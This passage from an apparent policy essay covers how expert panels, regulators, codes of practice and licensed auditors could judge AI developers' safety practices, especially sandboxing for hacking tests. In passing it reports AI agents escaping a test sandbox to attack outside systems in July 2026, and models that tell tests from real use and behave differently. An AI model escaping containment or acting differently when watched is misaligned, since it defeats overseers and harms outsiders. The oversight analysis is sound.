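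Panels record disagreement in different ways. Committees of the National Academies try to agree on one text, and a member who can't accept it may attach a dissent. The committees that advise the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new medicines vote in public, and members explain their votes. A court deciding whether a practice is generally accepted would learn more from a split vote than from a unanimous statement kept vague so that every member could accept it.

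The FDA is legally free to disagree with its expert committees, even when a vote is lopsided. In November 2020, one committee considered whether a particular trial was good primary evidence that the drug aducanumab worked against Alzheimer's disease. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. The FDA approved the drug the following June by a faster route, which relied on the drug's effect on plaques in the brain, and three members of the committee resigned.

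A few panels make recommendations that others must follow. American health insurers must cover preventive services that the US Preventive Services Task Force, a volunteer body, rates highly. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement because the health secretary can remove the members and review their recommendations. By that reasoning, if Congress let a panel of AI specialists set binding rules for developers, a politician would probably need some control over the panel.

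### Food companies choose their own experts

American food law has made some safety decisions depend on general acceptance since 1958. A company normally needs FDA approval before it adds a new substance to food, but not if the substance is "generally recognized" as safe among "experts qualified by scientific training and experience". The exemption spared the agency from reviewing ingredients like salt and vinegar, but a company can also claim it for something new if generally available science supports the claim. The experts needn't be unanimous, though a serious dispute among them can defeat the claim.

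The law doesn't say who should find out what the experts think, and in practice the manufacturer does. It can hire a few toxicologists, get their agreement and start selling. It may also send the FDA a notice setting out its reasoning, but it doesn't have to. The agency normally replies within 180 days that it has no questions or that the notice doesn't adequately support the manufacturer's conclusion. Thomas Neltner, a chemical engineer and lawyer, estimated with colleagues in 2011 that manufacturers had made about 1,000 of these decisions without telling the FDA.

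In *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food Determined to Be Generally Recognized as Safe* (2013), Neltner, Alger and colleagues then examined who had made the safety assessments in 451 notices sent to the FDA from 1997 to 2012. An employee of the manufacturer made 22.4% of the assessments, and an employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer made another 13.3%. Panels picked by the manufacturer or its consultants made the remaining 64.3%. None came from a standing panel selected by an independent body. Ten people each sat on at least 27 of the 290 panels, and more than three-quarters of the panels included at least one of the ten.

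The study counted financial ties, so it doesn't show that any of the ingredients were dangerous. The FDA also saw the reasoning in these cases and could object. When a company sends no notice, the agency may learn of a problem only after people fall ill. In 2022 hundreds of people reported illness after eating a frozen lentil dish from Daily Harvest, which blamed an ingredient called tara flour. The FDA concluded in 2024 that tara flour was not generally recognised as safe.

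In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed the FDA to explore a rule that would stop companies from approving ingredients without telling the agency. The FDA listed a compulsory notice rule on its published agenda that September, and by the end of the year it had sent a draft to the White House for review. Notice remains voluntary until a final rule takes effect. Manufacturers would still choose the experts under such a rule, but the FDA could see whom they had chosen and why those experts agreed.

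A similar exemption for hacking tests would let a developer pay three of its former engineers to declare its sandbox generally accepted. It would be much safer if an outside body picked the experts and a regulator received their reasons before the test began. The same ten people could still appear on most of the panels, since even fewer people know how to contain an AI agent than how to assess a food additive.

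### Engineers choose a practice and an inspector can object

Refineries and chemical plants follow a stricter version of the same idea. Since 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, has required companies that handle large amounts of highly dangerous chemicals to document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". The rule doesn't list these practices, so each company picks its own, usually from codes published by bodies such as the American Society of Mechanical Engineers or the American Petroleum Institute. A company may also use an internal standard that protects people at least as well.

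An inspector can challenge a company's choice of code by showing that engineers don't recognise it, that it doesn't cover the hazard, or that the plant doesn't follow it. OSHA can then cite the company, which may contest the citation before an independent commission, where OSHA must prove its case. The inspector can't cite a company just because she prefers a different accepted code. If the chosen code doesn't cover a hazard, the company has to find another practice that does.

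Industry has defended employers' freedom to select the practices they follow. When OSHA told its inspectors in 2015 how to interpret the rule, trade groups challenged the guidance in court. The agency replaced it the next year as part of a settlement, and the new guidance makes clear that employers make this choice.

An accepted practice can still be deadly. In March 2005 workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower, and a drum vented flammable liquid into the open air instead of sending it to a flare. The resulting explosion killed 15 people. In 1992 OSHA had cited the refinery's previous owner for a similar drum, but it withdrew the citation in a settlement after the owner relied on an industry guideline that allowed such drums.

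The engineering rule is still a better model for AI than the food rule, because a developer would have to name its practice before testing and an inspector could then compare the actual network with it. An inspector would have struggled to do this in June 2026, when developers had little to cite beyond their own policies and no published code classed reading a sample of transcripts as inadequate. Since October, an inspector could cite the ten federal practices and ask the developer to explain any gap. OSHA's rule works as well as it does because engineers had been writing codes for most of a century before it, whereas AI developers have barely started.

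### Europe's code and its scientific panel

The EU has tried to produce a code quickly without letting the companies write it. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, but leaves the details to a code of practice. The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting and appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs to lead four working groups. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups could take part. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chaired the group on technical safeguards.

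The chairs wrote the text after reading the comments, so a few developers could not block it as they might in a standards committee. They went through three drafts and published the final code in July 2025, about ten months after the first meeting. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act's mandatory duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company that breaches its duties under the Act up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

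Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that had counted corporate members on Europe's standards committee, complained that leading developers got separate workshops with the chairs. Some such contact is hard to avoid when developers hold most of the evidence. Publishing a full record of those meetings would address much of the complaint.

The code requires every signatory to consider certain risks, including serious cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The independent chairs settled much of how developers should reason, but they left the hardest value judgement, how much risk is acceptable, to the developers, at least initially. Each company proposes its own answer and justifies it to the AI Office.

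The Act also provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, whom the Commission selects. Members must be independent of AI developers and declare their interests publicly. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. The Commission, which alone can issue orders, may then request documents, evaluate the model and eventually require the company to restrict or withdraw it.

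It is uncertain how much this would help with hacking tests. An agent can escape months before the developer puts the model on the European market, and lawyers may well dispute how far the Commission's powers over marketed models cover tests of unreleased ones.

### A panel that certifies nothing

Bengio also chairs the much larger group behind the International AI Safety Report. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the second edition brought together more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Its listed contributors come from universities, think tanks and evaluators such as Apollo Research. The report summarises research on what general-purpose models can do, what risks they pose and how well safeguards work, but it makes no policy recommendations and does not approve any company's practices.

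That makes it less useful in a dispute over accepted practice, but still relevant. The 2026 edition, released in February, found that some models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, and that risk management techniques remain fallible. Lawyers for Hugging Face could cite this to show that developers had reason to distrust their tests five months before the break-in, but not to show that careful developers monitored those tests live.

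Governments can comment on drafts of the report but cannot veto its findings. The newsletter post *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (equitablefutures, 2026) quotes Bengio as saying that the United States gave feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. He called this "largely symbolic" but added that wider agreement would be better. The missing signature may matter more in an American courtroom, where a developer's lawyer could tell the jury that the US government had not endorsed the report.

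Private groups can convene panels too. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which an independent review panel grades companies on safety. A grade goes further than a summary of evidence because it depends on how the graders weigh different failings. A company with a low grade can fairly ask who chose those weights, and a court should ask too.

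### The science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, wanted experts to settle technical disputes through a process resembling a trial. He proposed an institution for this in 1967, and in 1976 a task force he led for a presidential advisory group described how to test the idea. Each side of a public controversy would have a scientist as its "case manager". Each manager would list the facts they relied on and accept or challenge the other's claims. The two would then argue the remaining disputes, with cross-examination, before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields. These judges would publish findings of fact without commenting on policy.

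The press called it the "science court". The idea attracted support in Washington, but no federal agency adopted it. The best-known attempt to hold one came in Minnesota, where farmers were fighting a high-voltage power line. Governor Rudy Perpich proposed a science court to examine the line's effects on health and safety, but the two sides couldn't agree on the terms. The protesters also wanted to debate whether anyone needed the line.

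Their objection shows why the plan was hard to carry out. People rarely fight over a power line only because they disagree about the facts, so a finding confined to the facts may not settle the dispute. Many scientists also disliked the courtroom format because it rewards advocates for winning rather than for admitting doubt. Others thought that judges could not keep values out of their findings, and Heather Douglas's example of the rat tumours supports them. A party that expects to lose also has little reason to take part, and Kantrowitz's judges would have had no power to compel it to.

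Exchanging claims before the hearing is still a good idea, and it resembles the meetings that opposing experts hold before Australian trials. An agency could require developers and their critics to do the same before it wrote a rule.

### California's four advisers

California may set minimum standards itself. In September 2026, the state's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws, in consultation with national experts. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the order revived parts of a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

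Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) named four advisers:

- Jason Goldman, an early product leader at Google and Twitter who became the first White House chief digital officer
- Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and the design of legal and regulatory systems
- Alondra Nelson, who directs a laboratory on science, technology and social values at the Institute for Advanced Study and once ran the White House science office
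- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who studies the governance of new science and technology and advised the US AI Safety Institute

The four are well suited to deciding how the state should divide power between agencies, companies and auditors, but not to writing a sandbox specification, because none of them is known mainly for attacking networks or testing frontier models. The governor's office said they would consult technical researchers. A governor with firm views on the subject appointed all four, and at least Goldman and Nelson had served in Democratic White Houses. A federal panel would have had to be more balanced, though that is no evidence that the four were wrong.

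The 2026 panel had less than eight weeks, which left little room to publish a draft and take in public comments. An earlier panel of academics took much longer to produce *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). According to the Governor of California (2025), that panel published a draft in March 2025 and took in public comments before finishing in June.

### Should the state set the baseline?

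Newsom released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. The Government Operations Agency prepared it after consulting the four experts and the state's Office of Emergency Services, though news reports often attribute it to the experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report's main claim about standards is that "the state, not companies themselves," should set the baseline.

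The executive order had told the agency to study, among other proposals, having auditors verify companies' documents against standards that the auditors themselves considered adequate. Under the published plan, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state would instead write the standards and licensed auditors would turn them into tests. This would move the value judgement from a private firm to a public body, which at least answers to voters.

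It isn't entirely clear which companies would have to follow the baseline. The governor's office says it would apply to all AI companies, but UA.News refers to major developers of advanced models. The narrower scope makes more sense for hacking tests, which small companies seldom run. CalMatters reports that the recommendations cover only catastrophic risk and would draw on national and international standards. California law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from one event. The July break-in apparently did far less damage than that, so the drafters would have to decide whether the baseline should also prevent smaller escapes.

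The state could save time by borrowing a private group's draft standards. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, supports the plan. He says in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the report approvingly cites Guidelight AI Standards, whose drafts he thinks are the best so far. But if a state agency with few specialists copied a draft without much scrutiny, the private group would in effect have written the law.

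The best argument against a state baseline is that developers know more than the state does. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), published eight days before the governor released his plan, explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices because they hold much of the technical expertise, but gives public bodies ways to check their claims. The report adds that premature rules may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

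The hacking tests suggest a compromise. A state rule requiring complete isolation would have gone out of date as quickly as one made by a judge, but a duty to halt after a severe alert would have held up much better. The state could set duties like this and a limit on the risk to outsiders, while developers chose the software. This would give up some of the flexibility that Carnegie values, but it would stop a company from exposing outsiders to whatever level of risk suited it.

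### How people responded

The first reactions were favorable, partly because the governor's office collected many of them. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), which draws on the office's releases, quotes praise from the Secure AI Project, the policy group LawAI, and AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing frontier AI. Xavier Becerra, who will become governor in January, said the companies "do not get to grade their own safety".

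Anthropic's response was friendly but narrower. According to CalMatters, its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged that the report had moved the discussion forward on issues such as independent evaluation. Cuéllar had co-led the state's 2025 expert panel and is also an author of the Carnegie report. He was well qualified to advise the state, and there is no sign that a future job influenced his advice. But his career shows how soon an independent expert in this field can become an industry representative. A state could reduce the problem by barring panel members from working for a developer for a year or two after they serve, though it would lose some good candidates.

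Some in the technology industry, as well as campaigners, support public standards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to enact safety and security requirements, beginning with "consensus safeguards", and to strengthen the public institutions that test models. According to Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, the technology coalition Chamber of Progress wants federal lawmakers to set such standards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly publish AI hazard levels within six months, each with its own required safeguards. The proposal follows the way American agencies already classify nuclear sites and laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

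Under these proposals, a public body would set requirements, but OpenAI's "consensus safeguards" could be much weaker than safeguards an agency imposes over a developer's objection. The phrase doesn't specify whose consensus would count.

### Staff, access and political control

A public body is more independent of developers than an authority of their own would be, but it has to find people who can do the work. A specialist on the normal federal pay scale earns at most just under $200,000 a year, and frontier developers pay experienced researchers several times that, much of it in shares. The UK's AI Security Institute has recruited from leading laboratories by paying more than the civil service usually does. Wiblin says that California's legislature would have to fund the agencies properly and that hiring should start at once. Otherwise, the state might have the power to reject a developer's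 sandbox but no staff able to judge whether it was any good.

Staff also need to see the evidence. The International AI Safety Report relies mostly on published research, and the UK institute depends largely on developers' cooperation. An agency with legal powers can demand logs and inspect a network without relying on that cooperation, which is its main advantage over a panel. But it may have to keep what it learns secret. Tucker (2026) reports in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that a new federal process could influence how companies develop advanced AI, although many of its details remain confidential. Some secrecy keeps attackers from learning about unpatched flaws, but a practice can hardly become generally accepted if most of the field isn't allowed to read it.

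Agencies are also often slow. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2012 that OSHA had taken more than seven years on average to issue a significant safety standard. Europe's code took ten months, which shows that a public body can move faster when independent experts do the drafting and companies are free not to sign. In California, Newsom's administration has drafted legislation, and Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that he wants lawmakers to pass it before he leaves office. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Wiblin notes that a special session could bring that date forward, and that companies may challenge the law in court on free speech grounds or for reaching beyond California's borders.

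An agency also depends on elected leaders, who can withdraw their support. In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the panel that advises the federal government on vaccines. CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported in September that neither candidate for governor of California would commit to Newsom's requirements. Two months later Becerra promised quick action on several of them. A developer planning next year's tests can't rely on his new position lasting, though the change may be a sensible response to new evidence.

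An independent commission would be harder to pressure. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) assessed a proposed ballot measure that would have created one in California, with power to regulate frontier AI companies. A commission whose members served fixed terms could set the limits on risk and appoint a separate technical panel, which would publish its evidence and any dissents. The commissioners should have to explain in writing why they overruled the panel on any matter of fact, but they should not have to defer to it on how much risk is acceptable.

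## Licensed auditors and who checks their competence

A commission can set a limit on the risk to outsiders, but someone must inspect a developer's laboratory to check that it complies. Governments employ few people who could do this, so several now plan to rely on private auditors approved by the state. Under such a scheme, someone sets the criteria that developers must meet, someone decides who is competent to audit, the auditor examines the developer, and someone acts on the result, perhaps by fining the developer or refusing to buy from it.

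An auditor is supposed to compare what a developer does with criteria that somebody else wrote. If the criteria are precise, that is all she has to do, but the vaguer they are, the more she has to decide for herself what good practice is. For example, if a rule only requires staff to answer a severe alert "promptly", she has to decide whether 40 minutes was prompt, and every developer that uses her will learn from her decision how fast its staff need to be.

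### Certifying the certifiers

ISO and IEC wrote ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI work. The ANSI National Accreditation Board, a private American body, had approved Schellman as a certifier. Schellman audited Anthropic against the standard and certified it, and customers could then take the certificate into account. Accreditation bodies check certifiers by reviewing their files and watching some of their audits. They also evaluate one another, but no higher body checks them.

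Anthropic announced the certificate in January 2025, six months before ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems. The new standard builds on an older general one that bars certifiers from advising clients on the systems they certify. It adds requirements for what an audit team must know about AI. A certifier that meets it should be able to tell whether a developer assesses its risks in an orderly way, but finding a security flaw in a sandbox takes a different skill. The developer also still chooses and pays the certifier.

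The PIP breast implant scandal shows how much such an audit can miss. For years the French company filled implants with cheap industrial silicone, while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland inspected its quality system and found it in order. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that such a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants, though it had to act if it saw signs of a problem. An auditor who reads an AI developer's sandboxing policy but never examines the network would be making the same kind of inspection.

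### What California enacted

On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors. AB 1405 controls who may sell certain audits, and SB 813 creates a higher grade of auditor, the independent verification organisation (IVO).

According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2029, to open a public registry of auditors. From that day, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit in California without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. For a frontier developer, the main such law is SB 53, which requires it to follow its own published framework, so the auditor would mostly check whether the developer had done so.

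Registering requires paperwork more than proof of skill. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, an auditor must submit its contact details, the laws it audits against, any certifications it holds, a description of its services and a written procedure that refers to recognised standards. Its reports must cover the audit's scope and limits, the results, remedies for any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules from the register and refer it to the Attorney General.

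Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or take on an audit if a financial or personal interest would be likely to impair their judgement. They also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible at the developer for what is being audited. The rule on auditors going to work for developers is much weaker. The enacted bill only stops them from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with the company while the audit is under way, so they can apply as soon as it ends. An earlier version barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after an audit.

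Licensed accountants in good standing are exempt from some of these rules because their own board supervises them. A good accountant can find out who approved a test and whether anyone signed off on an alert, but may know nothing about how AI agents escape sandboxes.

SB 813 requires more of an auditor. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must publish its criteria for designating IVOs and its procedures for suspending them by January 1, 2028. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they propose to use. The agency must consider at least whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, engages people with "sufficient technical expertise", manages conflicts of interest and is free of the developer's control. A developer may pay an IVO at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.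 Grounds for suspension include misleading reports, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity matters because the auditor may hold material that hackers want to steal.

The agency will have to decide what "sufficient" means. Because each applicant proposes its own methods, the agency could also designate two IVOs that would reach different conclusions about the same sandbox. It would then have approved two versions of good practice, perhaps without noticing. Working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help the agency identify standards. The agency must also consider existing standards, including those that developers have published, so a standard from the companies' planned Standards Authority could enter California's system.

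The act does not require developers to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. The act gives an IVO no right to see a developer's models or records, so the two sides would settle access by contract.

On September 18 Newsom signed an executive order to speed up the agency's work. The IVO criteria are now due by May 1, 2027, eight months early. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* puts the new deadline for key work on the registry at December 1, 2027, while Mondaq's article gives that date in one place and May 1 in another. The order can't bring forward the ban on unregistered audits, which the legislature set for January 2029, so California may have a registry for about a year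 before auditors have to register.

### The commission that lawmakers dropped

As enacted, SB 813 has many provisions about auditors but almost none about what an AI system must achieve. Earlier drafts would have given someone the job of setting those requirements. According to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General was originally to designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These organizations would have certified AI models, and a certificate would have given the developer some protection in court. Later drafts replaced the Attorney General with a new state commission.

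By June 2026 the commission was to have seven members and write two grades of standard. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a minimum grade, for complying with state law, and an advanced grade, for systems that go substantially beyond it. IVOs would have specialised in the advanced grade. Two commissioners were to come from AI businesses, one large and one small. The other five were to be the Attorney General, the president of the state's accountancy board, a civil society representative, a workers' representative, and an academic, the only member required to have a background in AI safety research.

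The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to set standards for AI in medicine, finance, transport and everything else. It also complained that the bill didn't say whether the commission had to follow the state's usual rule-making procedure, which includes public comment and court review. TechNet, a trade group, feared that rules would differ from state to state, since Ohio and Connecticut were working on different schemes. Supporters such as the Alliance for Secure AI answered that a standing body could revise its standards as the technology changed, whereas technical requirements in a statute might be obsolete before they took effect.

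The Chamber was right about procedure. Its point about expertise is strong for AI in general but weak for the hacking tests. For those, seven commissioners could appoint a working group of security engineers and decide for themselves how much risk to allow. The committee's staff made a similar suggestion about working groups.

A stranger problem in the draft was a clause that would have transferred the work to an "e-Safety Advisory Commission" if another bill, AB 1709, created one. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that Newsom signed AB 1709 on September 10, and that it also restricts addictive features on online platforms for users under 16. If lawmakers had kept the clause, a commission created by a law on children's online safety would have set standards for frontier models.

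Before the final votes in August, lawmakers removed the commission and both grades of standard, and gave what was left to the Government Operations Agency, which will judge auditors rather than AI systems. The act still makes an audit performed under "a standard identified under this chapter" relevant, though not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm, but it doesn't specify what such a standard must contain.

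### Compulsory audits

Illinois will go further from 2028, when its SB 315 will require developers of large frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. The California committee summarised the bill after the Illinois legislature had passed it with public support from OpenAI and Anthropic, but before the governor had acted on it. Auditors would have access to all reasonably necessary materials. They would report whether the developer had substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The Attorney General and state emergency officials could read the full report, and the public would get a summary.

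Illinois also requires auditors to work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, generally accepted auditing standards govern how an auditor plans the work, gathers evidence and stays independent, but not what the client should have done. Nobody has written an equivalent set for frontier AI. An auditor in Illinois could follow the accounting standards fully and still have to decide whether reading only a sample of hacking transcripts was a material failing.

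A federal proposal would give auditors more say over which safety practices count as generally accepted. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill under which a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), and each large developer would have to hire one twice a year. The IVO would check compliance with the law and also judge whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards were adequate. Judging adequacy is very close to what a jury does in a negligence case. But the centre could set standards of practice for IVOs and discipline those that fall short, so the auditors wouldn't have the final say.

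MLex (2026) reports that a bipartisan bill followed in July. It quotes Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

### Private regulators that compete

In a 2023 paper on "regulatory markets", Gillian Hadfield, who later advised California on its November report, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed giving private bodies a larger role. The government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would compete on price and method. The government would check whether the regulators achieve the outcomes and revoke the licences of those that don't.

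A government might limit each developer's hacking tests to a 1% chance per year of damaging an outsider's systems. One licensed regulator might require sealed networks, and another a guarded gateway with a monitor that stops the run automatically. If the gateway turned out to be as safe and allowed more realistic tests, developers would move to the second regulator. The government would have made the value judgement without having to know how to build a gateway. This division of labour is attractive, and it avoids writing one sandbox design into law.

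Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, promotes a similar scheme. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that IVOs could keep the facts about a model apart from the political choice of what to do about them. Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, replies that good evidence hasn't kept vaccines out of politics. Unlike the scheme in the 2023 paper, the current proposals, as he summarizes them, would have developers opt in, in return for some protection from liability.

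Scholl's main objection draws on the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid credit-rating agencies to grade the bundles. If one agency hesitated to give the top grade, the bank could go to another. The agencies had government recognition, much as IVOs would. But a strict agency lost business at once, while a lax one faced penalties only years later, and these were never large enough to threaten its survival. Scholl expects AI developers to shop for auditors in the same way. Their customers may not object, since a customer who buys a cheaper or more capable model bears little of the harm if an agent attacks a stranger.

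Defenders of the model can answer that the rating agencies never worked under a similar system. The government gave their ratings legal force without setting an outcome they had to achieve, and a 2006 law barred the federal securities regulator from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. Hadfield and Clark would make the licence depend on results. Their private regulators could also impose real penalties on a developer without having to drop it as a client, a power that Scholl notes is missing from Fathom's version.

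The reply works well for common harms and badly for rare ones. Suppose a lax regulator lets the yearly chance of damage rise to 5% per developer, five times the limit, and has four clients. With invented figures and independent risks, its chance of getting through five years without any accident is

0.95^20 ≈ 36%

A careful regulator that keeps its four clients at 1% has an 18% chance of at least one accident over the same period. The government could easily punish the careful regulator and renew the lax one's licence. The government would do better to count near misses, such as agents that reached the internet but did no harm, or to stage escapes itself and see whether the regulator's methods detect them.

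Paolo Bova and colleagues reached a related result in 2023 with a mathematical model of such markets. Paying private regulators only when they caught unsafe behaviour worked poorly, because developers adjusted their conduct to how hard the regulators were looking. It worked better to pay regulators routinely and withhold the money when they missed something they should have found. But a government can do this only if it has people who can find what the regulators missed, and the shortage of such people was a large part of the case for private regulators.

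### The evaluators who exist today

In 2025 the Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups opposing AB 1405 described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent". They had a reason to say so, but for frontier models they weren't far wrong. The same few organizations recur in accounts of frontier tests: METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. If California licensed five IVOs and found that one was careless, revoking its licence would remove a fifth of the supply. Scholl points out that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms for this reason.

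Developers have also controlled what evaluators see. Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*, reports that METR described having only "limited access" in a 2024 evaluation. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed legal terms that would improve on this by requiring developers to engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in them. The evaluator would get the unredacted risk report, the developer's most capable models and reasonable answers to its questions. It would publish its own review, including whether it disagreed with the developer about the level of risk. It would have to protect trade secrets and national security, but could otherwise publish what it liked, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review.

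Those terms give evaluators generous publication rights, which is often where their position is weakest. They are less suited to the hacking tests, because an evaluator can't find an open network connection from a risk report and a model. The federal draft would work better for those tests because it would give IVOs timely access to unredacted materials, staff and records. Anthropic suggested paying evaluators through government grants or a common fund, so that they would not depend on any one developer.

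In September, Amodei promised that Anthropic would embed outside evaluators, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Newsom's executive order then asked for advice on whether the state should require something similar. According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026), the requested study was to cover placing independent monitors inside the laboratories to conduct regular audits.

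An embedded evaluator can see how staff work day to day, which an annual visit won't show, but she may also come to share her hosts' view of which alerts matter. The federal nuclear regulator, which stations inspectors at American power plants, limits this problem by reassigning them after seven years at most. The plants pay for this oversight through compulsory fees but can't choose or remove their inspectors, whereas a company that hosts evaluators only under a voluntary pledge can do both.

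METR's investigation of the July 2026 incident used about $400,000 in AI model credits, before any salaries, according to a press report reproduced by the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney as *California is deciding who may verify AI*. OpenAI supplied the credits free, and the model came from the same family as those that had taken part in the attack. Twenty such investigations would use $8 million in credits alone. By comparison, the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) records the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the auditor programme would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year.

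METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it could hardly have done this work without the free computing credits OpenAI gave it. OpenAI also chose the dates that METR would examine. An evaluator can therefore refuse fees and still depend on the company it is investigating, both for computing and for the scope of what it examines, though neither fact shows that METR softened its findings. When the Government Operations Agency writes its criteria on independence, it should treat free credits as payment and require each report to disclose who set its scope.

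A related model used to read the evidence may also share the blind spots of the agents it is reading about, or rate their reasoning too favorably. An investigator could reduce this risk by running another developer's model over the same records and having people check the passages where the two models disagree, but that would cost more.

### Should the state choose the auditor?

California's November report would make the voluntary scheme compulsory. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes the report's plan for independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment. Including the earlier stages matters for the hacking tests, because developers run them before release. SB 813 requires the agency to judge an IVO's abilities on systems "in operation", and lawyers could argue over whether a model in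 a private test qualifies.

According to CalMatters, the report also recommends that the state license IVOs and revoke the license of any that fails to maintain enough independence or technical expertise. It suggests the state consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers hire them. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so they will be invited back.

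The best evidence for assigning auditors comes from a study of factory pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain plants had to hire auditors to measure their emissions, and Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in their smoke, but 59% did. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants polluted less.

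The researchers introduced these changes together, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to random assignment. The second team may have mattered just as much, and remeasuring a smokestack's emissions is easier than retesting an AI sandbox. But the study is direct evidence that auditors skew their results in favor of the clients who choose them, and that a regulator can largely prevent this.

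Scholl accepts that random assignment would prevent developers from shopping around for auditors, but thinks it would destroy the competition that is supposed to make auditors improve. This seems too pessimistic. The state could give more assignments to auditors whose findings hold up when someone repeats the work, so they would compete on accuracy. It would need to sort auditors by specialism first, since a random draw could otherwise assign a pathogen expert to a hacking test. Hadfield took part in the report, although in her own model the developer chooses its regulator.

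An example from finance suggests that the politics will be harder than the design. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain new securities. The final law only required the securities regulator to study the idea, and the regulator never adopted it.

The report also proposes a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, the state's planned public cloud. If evaluators could use CalCompute, and it could run models good enough for the work, they might rely less on credits from the companies they audit.

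### What an auditor of the hacking tests would need

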